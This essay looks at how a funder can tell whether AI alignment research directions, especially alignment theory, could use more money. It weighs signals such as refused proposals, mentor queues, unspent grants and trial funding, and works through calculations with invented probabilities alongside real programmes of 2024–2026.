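Open Philanthropy tried a call for proposals on a single subject: benchmarks that test how well AI agents, meaning language models that use tools, carry out long tasks. Berger puts its 2024 spending on such projects at roughly $25 million, which would be about half of what it committed to technical safety research that year. By March 2025, the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the benchmarks to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics.

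The subject suited a quick test because many software engineers and machine learning researchers can build a benchmark, and a company can try one out as soon as it is ready. A funder could see within a year or so whether the money had bought something useful. A call for theory proposals of the same size would probably fill more slowly, because far fewer people have the skills.

Even for benchmarks, $25 million in grants shows only that Open Philanthropy found that much work it wanted to fund. To estimate how much of the supply was new, we would need to know how many proposals it rejected and what the funded teams would have done without the grants, neither of which Berger reports.

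He did treat it as an open question whether the field as a whole could use more money. He wrote that whether Good Ventures should spend much faster on AI risks depended partly on whether his staff could find opportunities that would use the money quickly and cost-effectively. The 2025 call was a much broader test of this. It covered 21 research areas and had at least $40 million to allocate within a few months.

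### When the money goes into salaries

A trial can use its whole budget without producing more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared American government spending on research with the pay of scientists and engineers in a national survey of workers. Most research money goes on salaries and the number of scientists changes slowly, so when the government spent more, a significant part of the increase went into higher pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was tied to defence. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the spending's effect might be 30–50% too high. If so, about a quarter to a third of the research they credited to the spending never took place.

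A small direction could have the same problem if a $600,000 grant paid for a $40,000 raise for each of the 15 theorists. The direction's budget would grow by 20%, but the theorists would do no more research. (The raises might still be worthwhile if they kept two theorists from leaving for an AI company.) The funder should therefore compare researcher-months, not spending, before and after the trial.

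### People who change topic

Researchers from other fields could add to those months, but they may need more than a small grant to move. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied US National Institutes of Health grant calls that set money aside for particular topics. He compared each call's topic with scientists' earlier publications to see how far applicants would move from their usual work for a better chance of a grant. Getting scientists to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of expected funding. But those who pursued these grants seemed to be more productive, possibly by enough to offset the extra cost.

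A small call for proposals in theoretical research will mostly attract people who already work on similar problems. If no probability theorists apply for a $100,000 grant, the funder can't conclude that none could do the work, because they may have thought the grant too small to justify leaving their own research. The funder could record how close each applicant's earlier papers are to the direction, and offer two or three larger grants to see whether researchers from more distant fields apply.

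When someone moves, she should subtract the value of the work they left behind. Suppose an interpretability researcher who costs $200,000 a year was producing 1.3 units per dollar and produces 1.5 after moving to theory. The move gains 40,000 units a year, although the theory direction's records would show 300,000. If the researcher had been producing 1.8 units per dollar, the move would lose 60,000 a year. The old group loses less if it can find a good replacement.

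Founders can leave the largest gaps at their previous employers. Some of Resolution's new staff had been choosing and advising other people's projects at the AI Security Institute, so Resolution's hiring may overstate the growth in alignment research. If their departure contributed to the loss of the second round, part of Resolution's gain was a loss to researchers who would have applied.

### Old projects under new names

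A researcher who sees a call for alignment theory can use the funder's vocabulary to describe a project already under way. The researcher can do this honestly, because many projects fit several descriptions.

The Institute chose three of its 60 awards to illustrate the range of the Alignment Project, and two of them build on existing programmes. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI that judges how reliable information is and has as few goals of its own as possible. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test whether a training method that Silverstein had already helped develop makes the results of training more predictable. In the third, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems, which looks more like an addition to the field.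 The grants to LawZero and Stanford may still pay for experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. A funder would have to find out how much of each project was new.

The AI Security Institute asks applicants to its Challenge Fund to propose research that would not happen without its money, according to its *Grants* page. That is the right condition, but applicants have every reason to claim they meet it. The funder can check by asking for the team's current grants and the plans it had before the call for proposals. If a group of four had already promised a monitoring paper to another funder and still has four members a year later, the new grant has probably not added much monitoring research.

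### How long the offer lasts

A direction that can use more money may still fail a six-month trial. A funder who demanded an independent result after six months would have rejected all ten theory entrants in the earlier example. At six months, she can ask whether the group has hired and whether supervision is still adequate. At 12 months, she can ask whether a mentor relies on the newcomer's work. She needs to wait two or three years to see independent research.

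The researchers also have to consider what happens when the money stops. The Alignment Project could pay for doctoral students while they worked on a funded project, but not for a full four-year doctorate. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, committed $1 million to four Canadian projects within the same coalition, at up to $165,000 each a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). At the maximum rate, the money would last about 18 months. Short grants like these can attract work from people who already have a salary, but they are a poor test of how many people would make a career in the research direction.

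People can also plan careers around funding that later stops growing. The US Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then let it grow more slowly than costs. Universities had expanded in the meantime, and applications kept rising after the budget levelled off. According to the NIH, the share of research project applications that won a grant fell from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006. Anyone judging the increase in 2003 would have seen a field that could easily use twice as much money, but many scientists who had entered during the boom then had to compete for grants that were much harder to win.

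The funder can avoid part of this problem by announcing, along with the trial, what would lead to further funding. She could promise the theory direction another $2 million over three years if at least six proposals meet her standard, and publish the conditions so that researchers can judge their own chances. The promise costs her nothing if the proposals are poor. If she can't make it, a weak response from people with secure jobs elsewhere is little evidence against the direction, because they may have objected to the contract rather than the research.

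## Combining the signals into a funding decision

A funder may read the refused proposals, ask about queues and hiring, trace the money and perhaps run a small trial, but the results will rarely all agree. The theory direction might have both good applicants waiting for mentors and an institute with $5 million it can't spend. To combine such results, she needs to know what to expect from each signal under each explanation.

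| Signal | Capacity-limited | Misallocated | Low-merit | Commonest false reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications near the bar | Refused ideas would pass with better supervision or training | A large sum of fundable work has no money | Refused ideas stay below the bar however good the supervision | Counting every refusal as unmet need |
| Mentor and applicant queues | Only one side is waiting | Good applicants and suitable mentors are both waiting | Few strong people on either side | Taking a famous mentor's waitlist for a shortage of places |
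| Unfilled jobs | No qualified finalists, or managers with no time for them | Qualified finalists refuse offers because of pay | Good candidates doubt the questions are worth answering | Taking every vacancy for a lack of people |
| Committed but unspent money | Grantees hold it and cannot hire | A funder holds it while good proposals wait | A funder holds it after reading the proposals and finding them weak | Taking any large balance as proof that money is plentiful |
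| Ramp-up time | Newcomers take years to work alone, and few go on to supervise | Trained people are ready now | Newcomers learn quickly, but their results fall below the bar | Timing only the people who succeeded |
| Trial funding | The group hires late or overloads its supervisors | New work starts soon and clears the bar | The group hires on time, but the new work falls below the bar | Counting old projects under new names |

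The low-merit column is the least reliable, because a low-merit direction may look misallocated in every row until someone judges the work itself. Ramp-up time is the weakest signal for telling the explanations apart, because a direction where people train slowly may still have four experienced researchers with no money. It is more useful for deciding whether capacity is worth funding.

### A calculation with two signals

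The probabilities in this calculation are invented. The funder starts by giving the theory direction a 40% chance of being capacity-limited, 30% of being misallocated and 30% of being low-merit. Before looking for fundable but unfunded work, she writes down that the chance of finding a large sum of it is 20% if the direction is capacity-limited, 70% if it is misallocated and 10% if it is low-merit. She then looks and finds a large sum.

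She multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, which gives 0.08, 0.21 and 0.03. She then divides each result by their total, 0.32, to get her new probabilities. She repeats the steps when she learns that mentors and applicants are both waiting.

| | Capacity-limited | Misallocated | Low-merit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a large unfunded sum | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
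| After finding one | 25% | 66% | 9% |
| Chance that mentors and applicants both wait | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After finding both | 15% | 79% | 6% |

The second step is valid only if, under each explanation, the two queues are no more likely when the unfunded sum is large. Fashion can break that condition because it can increase the sum and the queues together. If a well-known theorist publishes an exciting result, more people write proposals on the topic, reviewers score them generously, and more applicants and mentors join the queues.

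Suppose one direction in five is fashionable, whichever explanation is correct, and the chances are as follows:

| | Capacity-limited | Misallocated | Low-merit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large unfunded sum, fashionable | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Large unfunded sum, not fashionable | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Both queues, fashionable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both queues, not fashionable | 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.15 |

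Averaged over all directions, these chances are the same as before. For a capacity-limited direction, for example, the chance of a large unfunded sum is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. But the chance of seeing both signals in such a direction is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.12, twice the 0.06 she assumed when she treated the signals as independent. This chance also doubles for low-merit directions, and hardly changes for misallocated ones.

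Her final probabilities are then 24%, 66% and 9%, almost the same as before she looked at the queues. They would be 40%, 45% and 15% if she knew the topic was fashionable, and 5%, 93% and 2% if she knew it wasn't. Finding out whether it is fashionable may therefore be more useful than collecting a third signal. She can check how many of the applicants and mentors were interested in the topic two years ago, and whether most of the proposals build on the same recent paper.

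Signals also overlap when they come from the same people. Someone on a fellowship waitlist may also have written one of the refused proposals, and the supervisor named in that proposal may be one of the waiting mentors.

### From an explanation to an action

What the funder should do depends on the likeliest explanation and on where the money or people are stuck.

- If the direction is probably misallocated and she has read the proposals, she should increase research grants, up to the cost of the fundable work she has found.
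- If good proposals are probably waiting because nobody has time to read them, she should pay for more grantmakers.
- If it is probably capacity-limited, she should pay for supervisors' time, training or a missing administrator, depending on which is scarce.
- If it is probably low-merit, she should leave it alone and write down what result would make her look again.
- If no explanation is clearly ahead, she should run a trial, provided that some possible result would change her decision.

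New grantmakers also need supervision. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a fellowship placement, with Jake Mendel among the mentors, in which newcomers assess incoming proposals, interview outside experts and pitch neglected projects to possible grantees. This could produce more grantmakers for small directions, but in the meantime it takes up the time of mentors, who are already scarce.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

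The best action isn't always the one that suits the most probable explanation. The table below shows the result of each action, in millions of units, compared with spending the same money at the funding bar. It uses the same invented returns for directions A, B and C, and adds a loss of 0.3 million for the harm to existing work when a rush of new juniors joins a capacity-limited direction.

| | Capacity-limited | Misallocated | Low-merit |
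| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million of research grants | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| $300,000 of supervision and training | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Leave the direction alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With probabilities of 15%, 79% and 6%, the research grants have an expected gain of about 310,000 units. If the funder allows for the chance that the topic is fashionable, the probabilities become 24%, 66% and 9%, and the expected gain falls to about 120,000. If she knows the topic is fashionable, the expected result is a loss of 180,000, even though misallocation is still the most likely explanation.

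Where only two explanations are in play, she can work out how sure she has to be:

probability of misallocation needed = loss if wrong ÷ (loss if wrong + gain if right)

If the alternative is a capacity limit, she needs 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. If the alternative is low merit, 50% is enough. A funder who thinks delay is very harmful, because early grants also train future supervisors, might double the gain to 1.2 million and would then need only 43% in the first case and 33% in the second. So two funders who agree on all the evidence about theory can still disagree about funding it.

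In the fashionable case, neither research grants nor training is better than leaving the direction alone (training loses about 10,000 units). But a perfect answer would be worth 350,000 units, because it would have a 45% chance of leading her to make research grants and gain 600,000 units, and a 40% chance of leading her to pay for training and gain 200,000. An open call that pays $3,000 each to develop 20 proposals costs $60,000 plus staff time, so it could be worth running even if it provided only a quarter of that value.

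### Capacity that arrives too late

The gain of 200,000 units from training depends on whether research done in three years will still matter. If powerful AI systems arrive first, new supervisors may have no time to use what they learned. In the example, training costs $300,000 and adds 500,000 units of later research, so it breaks even at a 60% chance that the later research comes in time.

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving said he thought superintelligence within two to three years was the most likely outcome, though he allowed that it could take ten. Suppose the funder gives superintelligence an even chance of arriving within three years. Training that takes three years then has an expected loss of 50,000 units. If the training took only one year, and the risk of superintelligence arriving were the same every year, the research would have a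 79% chance of coming in time, and the training would have an expected gain of about 100,000 units.

This slightly undervalues training, because it assumes that research that just meets the funding bar today will certainly be useful in time. A theorem proved this year may also need several years of further work before anyone can apply it. The funder should apply the same discount to slow research as to slow training.

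People who expect short timelines disagree about what to do. Iliad (2026), which trains mathematicians and other theorists for alignment, argued that the sooner people enter the field the better, and added three fellowship cohorts, all starting before the end of the year. It said the number and quality of its applicants also justified the expansion. Irving described Resolution as moving in the other direction, from building up the field to using AI agents. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, according to its *Sequent scale and automation*.

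The right choice depends partly on how long new researchers take to become productive. Iliad's *Announcing* describes a month-long introductory course that can lead to the fellowship, so a mathematician could finish both in about four months and could do useful supervised work before 2027. But organisations told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to show who can work independently, so a funder shouldn't count on the graduates to supervise anyone by then.

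### Alignment theory in October 2026

The theory direction with three senior researchers is a made-up example. Real alignment theory covers several lines of work, including learning theory, agent foundations and the theory of debate between AI systems, and most of the evidence a funder would need about it isn't public.

| Signal | What is known | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications near the bar | Two fictionalised proposals on singular learning theory, for $230,000 in total, refused for lack of money in 2023 | Empty for 2026 |
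| Mentor and applicant queues | 39 of 75 people ranked in the MATS theory track got no offer, and at least 16 of them had also ticked empirical work | Applicants probably waiting; mentors' side empty |
| Unfilled jobs | One theory group has paused hiring twice; Resolution has begun hiring | Empty |
| Committed but unspent money | Resolution's grant of up to $160 million | Too recent to interpret |
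| Ramp-up time | The lengths of several programmes | Empty |
| Trial funding | 60 Alignment Project awards, with no published count of theory projects | Empty |

The group that paused hiring, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), did so in January 2024, according to its *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, and again in April 2025, according to its *Researcher (expression of interest)*. Both notices gave a date when ARC expected to reopen hiring but no reason for the pause. It might have been short of money, which more funding could fix, or of time to supervise people, which more funding might not fix. Most of its team first came as visiting researchers, usually for ten weeks, so ARC could tell a funder how many visitors it wanted to keep but could not.

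The applicants' queue is the only signal the funder can use in a calculation. Suppose the chance of seeing good applicants waiting is 0.6 if theory is capacity-limited or misallocated, and 0.3 if it is low-merit. If she sees such a queue, starting again from 40% for capacity-limited, 30% for misallocated and 30% for low-merit, she reaches 47%, 35% and 18%. The queue makes low merit less likely but doesn't help her distinguish between the other two explanations. With these probabilities, $1 million of research grants has an expected loss of about 320,000 units, and training roughly breaks even.

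A few of the empty cells would take little work to fill. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists its topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so someone could sort the 60 awards by topic in a day or two. The Institute and MATS could fill in more by releasing their records of rejected theory proposals and of theory mentors' requests.

### Arguments about giving theory more money

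The main argument for giving theory more money is that it is neglected. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory, and thought this was because experiments had worked so well for them. He also thinks there may be easy discoveries left. Researchers have studied personas, the clusters of related traits in a model's behaviour, for only a year or two, so they have had little time to build a theory of them. When it launched in June 2026, Resolution argued that no large alignment organisation focused on theory. It also expected theory to suit AI agents, because people can use proofs to filter out false progress. If so, theory could use money for computing as well as for salaries.

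Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, called Resolution's projects "under-resourced research bets". He was reporting on Resolution's announcement, so a funder shouldn't count this as an independent opinion.

Two other cases show more specific signs of a shortage. Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, won a grant from ARIA to add people, but it can extend its ten-week fellowships only if it finds the money. Its funding terms also limit it to applicants in the UK. A funder could ask how many fellows Dovetail would have kept and how many good applicants lived abroad. OpenAI said that its £5.6 million for the Alignment Project would increase the number of already vetted projects that could get money. At the average of £450,000 per project, it would fund about 12. The programme includes complexity theory and game theory, but nobody has said how many of the extra projects were theoretical.

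Much of the case against more funding comes from people who want theory to grow. Resolution acknowledged that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was limiting how much money funders could use, and that its own recruiting might make the shortage worse. In a recruitment notice, PIBBSS, a programme for researchers entering alignment, describes the funding available to technical academics who move into the field as "vast". The notice is advertising, but it offers six weeks of mentored work towards a research proposal, so the organisers seem to think that good proposals are scarcer than money.

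A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* is closer to the low-merit view, thinking that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving the problem, and that assigning more people to it doesn't seem to work. But research can merit funding even if it falls far short of a solution. A proof that a popular training method must fail in certain conditions might be very valuable to a company about to use it.

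The $160 million grant also makes some of this evidence out of date. Resolution says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and the total is more than the $100–150 million it initially hoped to raise. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff in two years. At $200,000 each, 80 people would cost $16 million a year, so the $108 million base alone would pay them for nearly seven years. The money will run out sooner because Resolution pays more than most nonprofits and plans to spend heavily on computing. Still, a lack of funds is unlikely to stop an experienced theorist who wants to join a large group.

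Another $3 million would probably matter more to small groups and to early-career theorists, whom Resolution doesn't plan to train. Resolution has asked how the field could create postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. Funding a few of these positions, along with an open call limited to small groups, would test whether such people and their supervisors are ready. The funder should first ask Resolution how it plans to spend its small budget for grants to others, in case it is about to support the same groups.

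### Records worth keeping

The theory table has so many empty cells largely because programmes and funders don't publish their figures by direction. A funder can start with her own records:

- each application's direction, score and named supervisor, and the funding bar on the day she judged it
- the reason for each refusal: low value, no money, or nobody able to assess it
- what each refused applicant was doing a year later
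- pairs of mentors and applicants who would have worked together
- qualified finalists and refused offers for each job
- the dates when money was assigned, granted, paid out and spent
- the dates when each newcomer reached the three milestones
- her own probabilities, written down before she saw each result

The grantmaker should assign each application to a research direction when it arrives. If she does this after the decision, she may be tempted to file successful projects under the direction she favours.

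The records can gradually replace her invented probabilities. Suppose after some years she judges in hindsight that four directions were misallocated and five were low-merit. Three of the four had a large unfunded sum, and none of the five did. She should not set the chance that a low-merit direction has a large unfunded sum at zero, because seeing one would then rule out low merit. A common correction is to add two imaginary cases to each group, one with the signal and one without. The chance of a large unfunded sum then becomes 4 out of 6, or 0.67, for misallocated directions and 1 out of 7, or 0.14, for low-merit ones.

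A funder will learn the most in hindsight about directions where somebody spent money. If she funds only directions with a large unfunded sum, she won't find out whether some of the others could have used a grant. An occasional trial grant to a direction that looks unpromising would make her records a fairer sample.

### When applicants know what counts

Once researchers learn that a large unfunded sum attracts money, they have a reason to create one. They can split a project into three proposals, ask for more than they need, or resubmit weak ideas every round. Suppose that in half of the directions that would otherwise have shown no large unfunded sum, researchers produce one that reviewers accept. The chances of seeing one rise from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.85 and 0.55. Finding one then raises the probability of misallocation from 30% to only 39%, instead of 66%.

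The other signals can be distorted too. Mentors can rank more people than they have time to supervise, and groups can advertise jobs they don't intend to fill. A grantee afraid of looking slow can spend its balance on equipment in the last month of the year. Training programmes can shorten their ramp-up time by admitting only people who already do research. This is the most harmful of these distortions because it shuts out the newcomers a capacity-limited direction needs.

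A grantmaker whose employer judges them by how much money they move has a reason to rate borderline proposals as fundable. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a new colleague's likely contribution largely in those terms. To check for this bias, the funder could have someone with no stake in the total rescore a few proposals without knowing which were approved.

The funder can't keep her criteria secret for long, and researchers need to know what she will fund. But she can rely more on facts that are hard to fake, such as a supervisor's own list of the people they already supervise. If she checks two of every ten claims at random and excludes a group from the next round for a false one, exaggerating won't be worth the risk for most applicants.
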